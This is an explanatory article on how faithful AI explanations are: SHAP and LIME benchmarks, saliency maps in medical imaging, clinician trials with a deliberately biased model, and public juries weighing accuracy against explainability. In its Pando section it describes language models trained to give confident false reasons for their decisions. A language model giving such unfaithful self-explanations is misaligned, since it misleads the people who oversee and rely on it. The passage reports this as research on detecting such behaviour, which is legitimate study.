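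Bin Tareaf and colleagues used an EBM in their heart-attack study, so they could calculate exactly how much each input mattered to the model's predictions overall. They compared the resulting ranking of inputs with those from three post-hoc methods, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of input pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 1 is a perfect match, and random rankings average 0.

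| Method | Model it explained | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | EBM | 0.724 | 86% |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | EBM | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number of samples | EBM | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94% |

Kernel SHAP improved with more computation, but LIME did not. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that LIME got roughly half of the ten most important inputs wrong, which slightly overstates LIME's error. Their overlap score of 0.45 is the number of inputs shared by the two top-ten lists divided by the number that appear in either list, so about six of LIME's top ten were correct. LIME also received categories as whole numbers, which may have made the task harder because it fits straight lines.

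The TreeSHAP result is harder to interpret because TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, explained XGBoost, while the correct answers came from the EBM. The two models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.99, but the models could still have relied on different inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines cases in which SHAP explains models differently even though their predictions agree. Some of the mismatch may therefore reflect a real difference between the models. This can't account for the mismatches from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explained the EBM itself.

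A refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision, but the test scored overall rankings, in which errors about individual people can cancel out. Even a score of 94% would therefore not be enough to rely on these explanations in a refusal letter.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Most black-box models have no exact list of importances to compare an explanation with. But researchers can always run the model and see its outputs, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* uses those outputs as the correct answers. The idea is that a faithful explanation should contain enough information for someone to reconstruct the model's predictions.

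For SHAP, this means averaging the shares of everyone who has the same value of a feature, and then adding up the averages for a new person. Among the 1,000 recent applicants at Maria's bank, high debt has an average share of 11.6 points and a missed payment has one of 22 points. Added to the average risk of 20%, they give Maria a risk of about 54%. These are the results for all four kinds of applicant:

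| Applicant | Number of people | Bank's model | Rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 625 | 12% | 11% |
| High debt only | 175 | 20% | 26% |
| Missed payment only | 125 | 30% | 38% |
| Both | 75 | 70% | 54% |

The study scores such predictors by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the rebuilt version reproduces. A perfect copy scores 1, and a version that gives everyone the average output scores 0. The rebuilt version of the bank's model scores 0.85.

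The researchers did this with four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets. SHAP scored 0.80 on average and LIME 0.54. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, which both draw one curve per feature, scored about 0.70 and 0.71. LIME scored low partly because it understated the size of effects. When the researchers rescaled its curves to fit the model, its score rose to 0.76.

SHAP's lead depended on the data. A partial dependence plot shows, for each value of a feature, what the model's average prediction would be if everyone had that value. The researchers prove that adding up these curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model when the features are independent. On artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP was very slightly worse than partial dependence. On real data, where features are usually correlated, SHAP was ahead by 0.096.

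They also used known answers to test the scores that other researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise or by shuffling the effects among a feature's values, then checked whether each score rated the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, and their own score did so 97% of the time. But complexity and sparseness, two scores that favor explanations concentrated on a few features, rated the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. A bank that chose its explanation method by either of these two scores could easily end up with a worse one.

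### Planted rules in language models

Language models can explain themselves in words, and researchers can also use tools that examine their internal workings. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared how much these explanations and tools help someone predict what a model will do. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each version learned a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

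A third of the versions also learned to give the true reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a confident false reason, based only on facts that the tree didn't use. The remaining third had no training in giving reasons.

GPT-5.1, a much larger language model, played the investigator. It saw ten of a version's decisions, along with the output of at most one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the result matched the decisions of the version under investigation, with a margin of error of about two percentage points:

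| Extra information for the investigator | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

True reasons were at least as useful as any tool. False reasons did little harm to accuracy, probably because the investigator could also check them against ten real decisions. However, the investigator still included facts from the false rule more often than chance would explain.

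Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, were the only tools for examining a model's internals that reliably helped. The logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate layers into words, and circuit tracing, which maps the routes information takes through the network, were no better than having no tool. Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the car-buying models. Whether a fact belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. A tool that gives colour a high score whether or not the model uses it can't reveal the rule.

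Even with the best tool, the investigator failed to discover much of the harder rules. When a rule used four facts, relevance patching raised the investigator's score for identifying them from 34 to 57 out of 100, but its predictions improved only from 57% to 61% correct. An investigator that knows a rule depends on a car's horsepower still doesn't know the cut-off or how horsepower combines with the other facts. Similarly, an applicant can't work out the cut-offs or how the reasons combine from a refusal notice that only lists four reasons.

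The planted rules make Pando a fairly easy test, because a real model's behaviour rarely depends on a short list of labelled facts. The rules also describe only what the models do, and nobody knows whether the trained models use anything like a decision tree internally. Pando therefore measures how well a tool helps predict decisions, not whether it describes the computation correctly.

### Must explanations be wrong?

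Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. She argues that users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust either the explanation or the black box.

This argument is convincing for an explanation of the whole model, but an explanation of one decision can be completely true and much simpler than the model. "You would have got the loan with low debt" is true of Maria's application however complicated the bank's model is. In Pando, a decision tree that uses four facts contains 15 tests, but the true reason for any one decision involves only four of them. However, such an explanation leaves out the rest of the model. The white law students' counterfactuals, for example, were true but did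 not reveal that the network used race.

The overall rate of agreement is a poor way to judge a stand-in because the errors can all fall on one group, as the rebuilt version of Maria's bank shows. With the bank's limit of 35%, the rebuilt version makes the same decision as the real model for 875 of the 1,000 applicants, or 87.5%. It refuses the other 125, whom the bank would accept, and they are the people whose only problem is a missed payment. Someone in that group who relied on the rebuilt version would see no point in applying.

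Whether this makes the explanation useless depends on what people want it for:

- *Finding faults.* An explanation can be wrong fairly often and still help developers, as LIME did with the message-sorting program. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations this way, as signals to use alongside other checks. Disagreement can help too. In *XALIGN* (2026), conflicts between SHAP and LIME mark the regions where an analyst should look more closely before accepting an explanation.
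- *Giving someone reasons.* A high average is little comfort to a refused applicant like Maria, who needs the explanation to be right in her own case.
- *Ruling out a dangerous pattern.* Here a 10% error rate is hard to accept. A small group, like the asthmatics in the pneumonia data, could fall entirely within that 10%. A regulator has a further problem, because people can build biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

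Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never uses race. She would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions". The objection also applies to the rebuilding test, which compares only outputs. When two features are closely correlated, an explanation could attribute the effect of one to the other and still score well.

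*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* replies directly to Rudin. The black-box models in the study had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the additive model. Predictors rebuilt from SHAP explanations of the black boxes reached 0.895. The researchers conclude that an accurate black box with explanations works well, because people keep its accuracy and learn nearly as much as they would from the interpretable model. They add that this doesn't settle questions about auditing or people's ability to contest decisions.

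But the black boxes were more accurate because they could use combinations of features, and the researchers say no additive explanation can convey these. Someone who picks the black box for the extra 0.017 therefore gets an explanation that omits the source of the extra accuracy. In Maria's case, the combination of high debt and a missed payment led to the refusal.

### The impossibility theorem

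SHAP does not measure how a model would respond to a change in its inputs. But an applicant who learns that her income has a SHAP share of +10 points will probably assume that earning more would lower her risk. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how badly it can go wrong. Their theorem covers every feature attribution method with two properties:

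- *Completeness*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the shares add up to the model's output minus the reference group's average.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own curve.

SHAP has both, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

For example, two models might estimate risk from income alone and both give the applicant a risk of 30%. A slightly higher income would lower her risk in model A and raise it in model B. Risk can follow any curve at incomes further from hers, so suppose both models average 20% over the reference group. With only one feature, its SHAP share is her risk minus the average, which is 30 − 20 = +10 in both models, so the share doesn't show whether a higher income would help or hurt her.

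Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. Suppose a user has any rule at all for deciding from a feature's share whether the output rises or falls with that feature. In the worst case,

chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the shares can guarantee a better result than guessing.

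The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values and that some of the reference group lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be almost any function, including one that behaves quite differently near the applicant than further away. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough to meet this assumption. The guarantee fails because the user knows nothing else about the model. A user who knew that risk never rises with income could rule out model B at once.

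Because worst cases may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at showing whether a feature should go up or down, or whether it mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the image data.

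This is consistent with the rebuilding test, in which SHAP did best and LIME worst, because the two tests measure different things. The rebuilding test combines the shares of hundreds of people into curves and checks whether they add up to the right predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues take one person's share and ask what would happen if that person's feature changed. SHAP can be good at the first task and useless for the second, so there is no general answer to which method is most faithful.

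The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, but applicants rarely care about the effect of earning one pound more. An EBM's owner can look at the whole income curve instead of a single number. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which affects even simple functions when features are correlated, and shows that assigning shares to groups of features can avoid it.

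The most direct option is to run the model on altered cases, which is also how a bank can verify a counterfactual. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The check produces no false alarms and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time, provided the output can't change too abruptly. At the speeds in the heart-attack study, 20,000 runs would take the EBM a fraction of a second and TabICL, the slowest model in that study, just over four minutes.

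However, these runs test only what someone has thought to check, which is why the researchers in the 1990s abandoned their pneumonia network.

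## Chest images: heat maps and the doctors who use them

Testing a model on altered cases is harder with images. A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, contains 50,176 brightness values, compared with 23 facts about a loan applicant. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so many people expected readable models to fail on images, and developers mostly use a black-box network and add an explanation afterwards. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) reports that such post-hoc methods dominate clinical AI, and for images these are usually heat maps.

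### How a heat map is made

A heat map, or *saliency map*, is a feature attribution for pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the basic version, which uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

S is the network's score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If the score is 0.700 and making one pixel brighter by 0.01 raises it to 0.703, the gradient for that pixel is about 0.3. Backpropagation, the procedure that networks use in training, computes the gradients for all 50,176 pixels in a single backward pass, so the program doesn't have to change the pixels one by one.

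These maps often look like scattered dots. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that produces smoother ones from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, often 7 by 7 cells, and each grid has high values where the image contains a certain pattern. Grad-CAM works like this:

1. For each grid, the program calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the values in the grid rose slightly. The average over all cells is the grid's weight.
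2. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
3. It sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the areas that support the diagnosis.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the grids' values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears in a warm colour. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, so it stays blank.

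Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the X-ray, so Grad-CAM can't outline anything small. Both methods also show only where the network found something. If the heat map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to fluid, to the edge of the heart, or to a texture from the X-ray machine.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of faithfulness. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything. A faithful map should therefore change when the weights are replaced.

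Researchers randomised the layers of a network trained on photographs one after another, starting at the output. The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map even when all the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation.

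In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels for over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They compare this to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans, and argue that an explanation that stays the same did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

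The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. The outline of a bird seems to explain the label "bird", just as the outline of a lung would seem to explain "pneumonia", so looking at the maps is a poor way to check them. With Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the bird after several of the model's layers had been scrambled, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

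*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained each network to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so this kind of test gives little reason to prefer either method. This is a good objection because, when a picture has only one main object, a faithful map can look much like a map of edges.

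Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A method that coloured pixels using random numbers generated from the network's weights would pass without explaining anything, because scrambling the weights would completely change its map.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps on chest X-rays. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they measured how accurately seven saliency methods located the signs of ten common conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate, but all seven were significantly less accurate than radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, probably in part because its heat maps have a coarse grid.

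This is a problem for anyone using a heat map to find disease, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful to the network. A map that misses the diseased area may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something other than the disease, which the hospital would want to know. Comparing the maps with radiologists' judgments can't distinguish between these two cases.

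More recent work has not solved the problem. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that explanations of cancer-imaging models are still unstable, differ between methods and often match the model's logic poorly. It warns that these explanations can add their own uncertainty to the model's.

### Networks that compare patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, took a different approach. Their group at Duke University, which included Rudin, built an image network called ProtoPNet that is meant to be readable without a heat map added afterwards. It compares parts of a new image with *prototypes*, which are parts of training images that it selected during training. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the calculation:

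1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a coarse grid. Each cell contains a list of numbers that describes one patch.
2. The program calculates the squared distance between each patch's numbers and those of each prototype. A smaller distance means that the two are more similar.
3. It gives each prototype a similarity score, based on the patch that matches it best.
4. It multiplies the scores by fixed weights, adds them up for each diagnosis, and converts the totals into probabilities.

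Suppose two prototypes from pneumonia patients get similarity scores of 2.0 and 1.5, two from healthy people get 1.0 and 0.5, and every weight is 1. The totals are 3.5 for pneumonia and 1.5 for healthy, which gives an 88% probability of pneumonia. A doctor can follow this sum as easily as CURB-65 and see each patch next to the prototype it matched.

Using prototypes seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined match some of the best image models, though a doctor would then have several sets of prototypes to review. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, also reports that making these networks readable does not reduce performance, but adds that they are harder to train. It also describes Gen-ProtoPNet, a version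 with more flexible prototypes whose designers used it to sort chest X-rays into normal, COVID and pneumonia. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) gives Gen-ProtoPNet's accuracy as 87.27%, compared with 88.54% for the baseline model. That is about 13 more errors per thousand images, a small difference that could matter in a large hospital.

The more serious objection is that only the last step is readable. An ordinary black-box network still produces the numbers that describe each patch, and patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a person. A doctor may also think two patches match because of their shape when the network matched them because of their contrast. According to the 2021 review, noise and JPEG compression can also corrupt the similarity scores, often without changing the image in a way people can see.

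*This Looks Like That, Because ...* proposes measuring how much each match depends on features such as colour, shape and texture. This would make the matches easier to understand, but it is a post-hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary.

### 457 clinicians and a biased model

Even a faithful heat map helps a patient only if the doctor draws the right conclusion from it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment that tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

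Each participant reviewed cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with estimates from a reasonably accurate model and three with estimates from a deliberately biased one. Of the 457 participants, 226 also saw heat maps that showed which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

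The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers trained it to predict age but presented its output as the risk of pneumonia, so it rated patients aged 80 or over as high risk. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI | 95% confidence interval for the change |
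|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – | – |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful effect remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Without heat maps, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have, The Hospitalist reports. The heat maps hardly reduced these false diagnoses.

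The failure is striking because these heat maps were about as clear as such maps get. They correctly highlighted the bones, so faithfulness wasn't the problem. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong areas and stop relying on it.

The study was an online survey, and people may look more carefully when a real patient is at risk. Radiologists might also have understood the maps better than the clinicians in this study did. But specialists don't seem to gain much from the maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last increase was not significant. Good evidence is scarce, as the review rated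 only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

Clinicians may still like the maps. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM as highly understandable and trustworthy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a project with 112 clinicians and developers in which the clinicians cared most about whether explanations made clinical sense, and a map that highlights the lungs makes clinical sense even if the network didn't use that area.

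### When explanations improve decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found similar results outside medicine. They gave 1,626 people an AI assistant for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, or answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do best by simply following it.

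On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the most influential words. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, highlights helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

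A study that includes only correct advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the AI was right in every case, so clinicians would also have improved if they had just followed its advice more often.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

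Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, doctors will become less useful for checking image models as the models overtake them.

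However, the average for "explanations" combines very different kinds of explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test how explanations interact with other factors. In some experiments, explanations clearly reduced *over-reliance*, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

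The route made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, the route reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much less work than solving a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right…") did not help in a medium-sized maze, since people had to trace them step by step. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, so people seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

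Whether an explanation helps depends mainly on whether it makes the AI's answer easier to check, as Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and people with AI failed to beat the better of the two. In the remaining three, people with AI did beat both, but showing them only the AI's answer and confidence also worked, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, so the pattern is less convincing than it looks. The maze experiments support their argument more directly because they varied the effort of checking while keeping the task the same.

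By this standard, faithfulness is not enough. A heat map can correctly show which part of the lung the network relied on, but the doctor still has to decide whether that part shows pneumonia or heart failure, which was the original task. One of the failures in Fok and Weld's table is a study of image classification that used both heat maps and prototypes.

A heat map should be more useful when the difficulty lies in *finding* something. A doctor who has overlooked a tiny fracture may recognise it at once when the map marks it. But the map has to be precise, and Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on small findings. A blank map also can't rule out a fracture.

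### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are not good enough to guide decisions about individual patients. They say developers should instead test models rigorously, on patients from the hospitals where they developed the model and from elsewhere. They call this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explainability, and they warn against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

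The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports them. The heat maps did not protect clinicians from the model that predicted age, but checking its false alarms among patients over 80 would have exposed the problem before anyone used the model. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may care more about whether a source is reliable than about how it works, and that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

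Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that even rigorous clinical validation can't prevent people from losing control of these systems. In their 2022 draft, they called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", but in the published article they call it only "a useful tool".

The strongest evidence for their reply is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, which people found by reading a rule. Validation at other hospitals would probably have missed it too if those hospitals gave asthmatics the same intensive care. A trial that used the model to decide whom to admit could have revealed the error, but only after sending asthmatics home.

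That example supports readable models, though, and heat maps only indirectly. ProtoPNet offers part of this advantage for images, since a doctor can look through its prototypes before anyone uses the model and reject a prototype that shows a collarbone instead of a lung.

Validation also has to be carried out to be useful. Medical Economics' *JAMA medicine is flying blind on AI* (2025) reports on an expert review that found AI already in use across almost all of health care, but still little evidence of its real-world value. A hospital that drops explanations in favour of validation may therefore end up with neither.

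Explanations and validation can also be used together. Someone testing the age model could look at hundreds of heat maps, notice that they repeatedly highlight the bones, and then measure the model's errors by age. By contrast, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw only three cases from a biased model and had to diagnose a patient each time.

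## Citizens' juries: choosing between accuracy and explanation

Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to rely on thorough testing instead of explanations. Patients might disagree, and in February 2019 researchers put a similar choice to two citizens' juries in England. A *citizens' jury* is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question, discuss it and then vote. Its votes should be a better guide than a quick survey to what people would endorse if they were well informed.

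The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester jointly commissioned the juries. The jurors had to decide whether AI systems should give explanations even if that makes their decisions less accurate (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

### Five days in Coventry and Manchester

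Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. The organisers chose jurors from 451 applicants so that they roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and paid them £500 each. They also tried to match the public's views on automation. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors were not very or not at all comfortable with automated systems making more decisions without human intervention.

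On the first two days, the jurors heard from a statistician, a data protection lawyer, a computer scientist who argued for accuracy and a professor of robot ethics who argued for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI:

- *Stroke.* The system diagnoses strokes from symptoms, medical history and brain scans.
- *Kidney transplants.* The system sorts waiting patients by the risk that their body would reject a kidney, and only low-risk patients get priority.
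- *Recruitment.* The system picks the job applicants who seem most likely to perform well and offers them interviews.
- *Criminal justice.* The system decides which people charged with minor offences can go on a rehabilitation programme instead of to court.

In each case, the jurors chose between the same three systems, which van der Veer and colleagues describe as follows:

| System | Method | Accuracy | Explanation |
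|---|---|---|---|
| A | If-then rules written by experts | 75% | Full |
| B | Random forest | 85%, like a human expert | Partial: which inputs matter, but not how |
| C | Deep neural network | 95% | None |

In 1,000 decisions, system A would make 250 mistakes and system C would make 50. These are the votes of both juries together:

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
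| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Ramachandram and colleagues had guessed that most people would hesitate to trust an accurate diagnostic tool that explains nothing. Most of these jurors chose such a tool, including many who were uneasy about automation at first. The recruitment result is less certain than the others because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

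### Why the jurors chose differently

For stroke and kidney patients, the jurors mainly wanted a fast and correct decision. They noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and that patients can't change the medical facts behind a kidney match. One juror compared a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Some also hoped that a more accurate system would waste fewer kidneys and save the health service money.

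In the other two scenarios, recruitment and criminal justice, jurors thought people could use an explanation: a rejected applicant could improve, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also expected more bias in data about employees and offenders, and wanted people to be able to find it. Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because there might not be one best person for the job. But some jurors pointed out that human recruiters and police officers are biased too, and that AI might correct this.

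Thirteen jurors said it was very or fairly important for kidney patients to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that provided any. At least ten jurors therefore wanted an explanation, but not if it meant more failed matches.

### Ratings from 2,475 people

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues found the same difference in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). They first asked how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions, even if the AI was accurate. Representative samples in both countries gave an average rating of about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 across a range of uses. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI allocated something scarce.

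Those uses differed in other ways, so the researchers next described low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same decision to 84 people, and did the same for scarcity. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. In another study, the AI's accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%, and people wanted explanations almost as much at 90% as at 60%.

Participants then moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In samples of 112 and 1,344 people, the average answer favoured accuracy. High stakes and scarcity had earlier made people value explanations more, but when people had to choose, these conditions made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy.

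The preference for accuracy was modest, though. The average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many people probably leaned the other way. In the larger sample, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, both factors had extremely small effects. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is never right is useless however well people understand it. Nussberger and colleagues add that their instructions defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it seem more important.

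The jurors said they wanted explanations where someone could use them, which fits their votes better than the stakes do. High stakes can't account for the votes, since a criminal charge is serious too and most jurors gave up accuracy there. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019) lists several other differences that might matter, such as urgency and whether the data come from science or from human judgments, but four scenarios are too few to separate their effects. The witnesses also differed, as jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker in two scenarios, but in the other two from professionals who would use the system, not from applicants or offenders.

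### Explanation or appeal?

People may want an explanation mainly because it helps them to challenge a decision. If so, a right of appeal might serve them better. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two separately. They showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the probability that people chose a system:

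| Change to the system | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
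| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 points |

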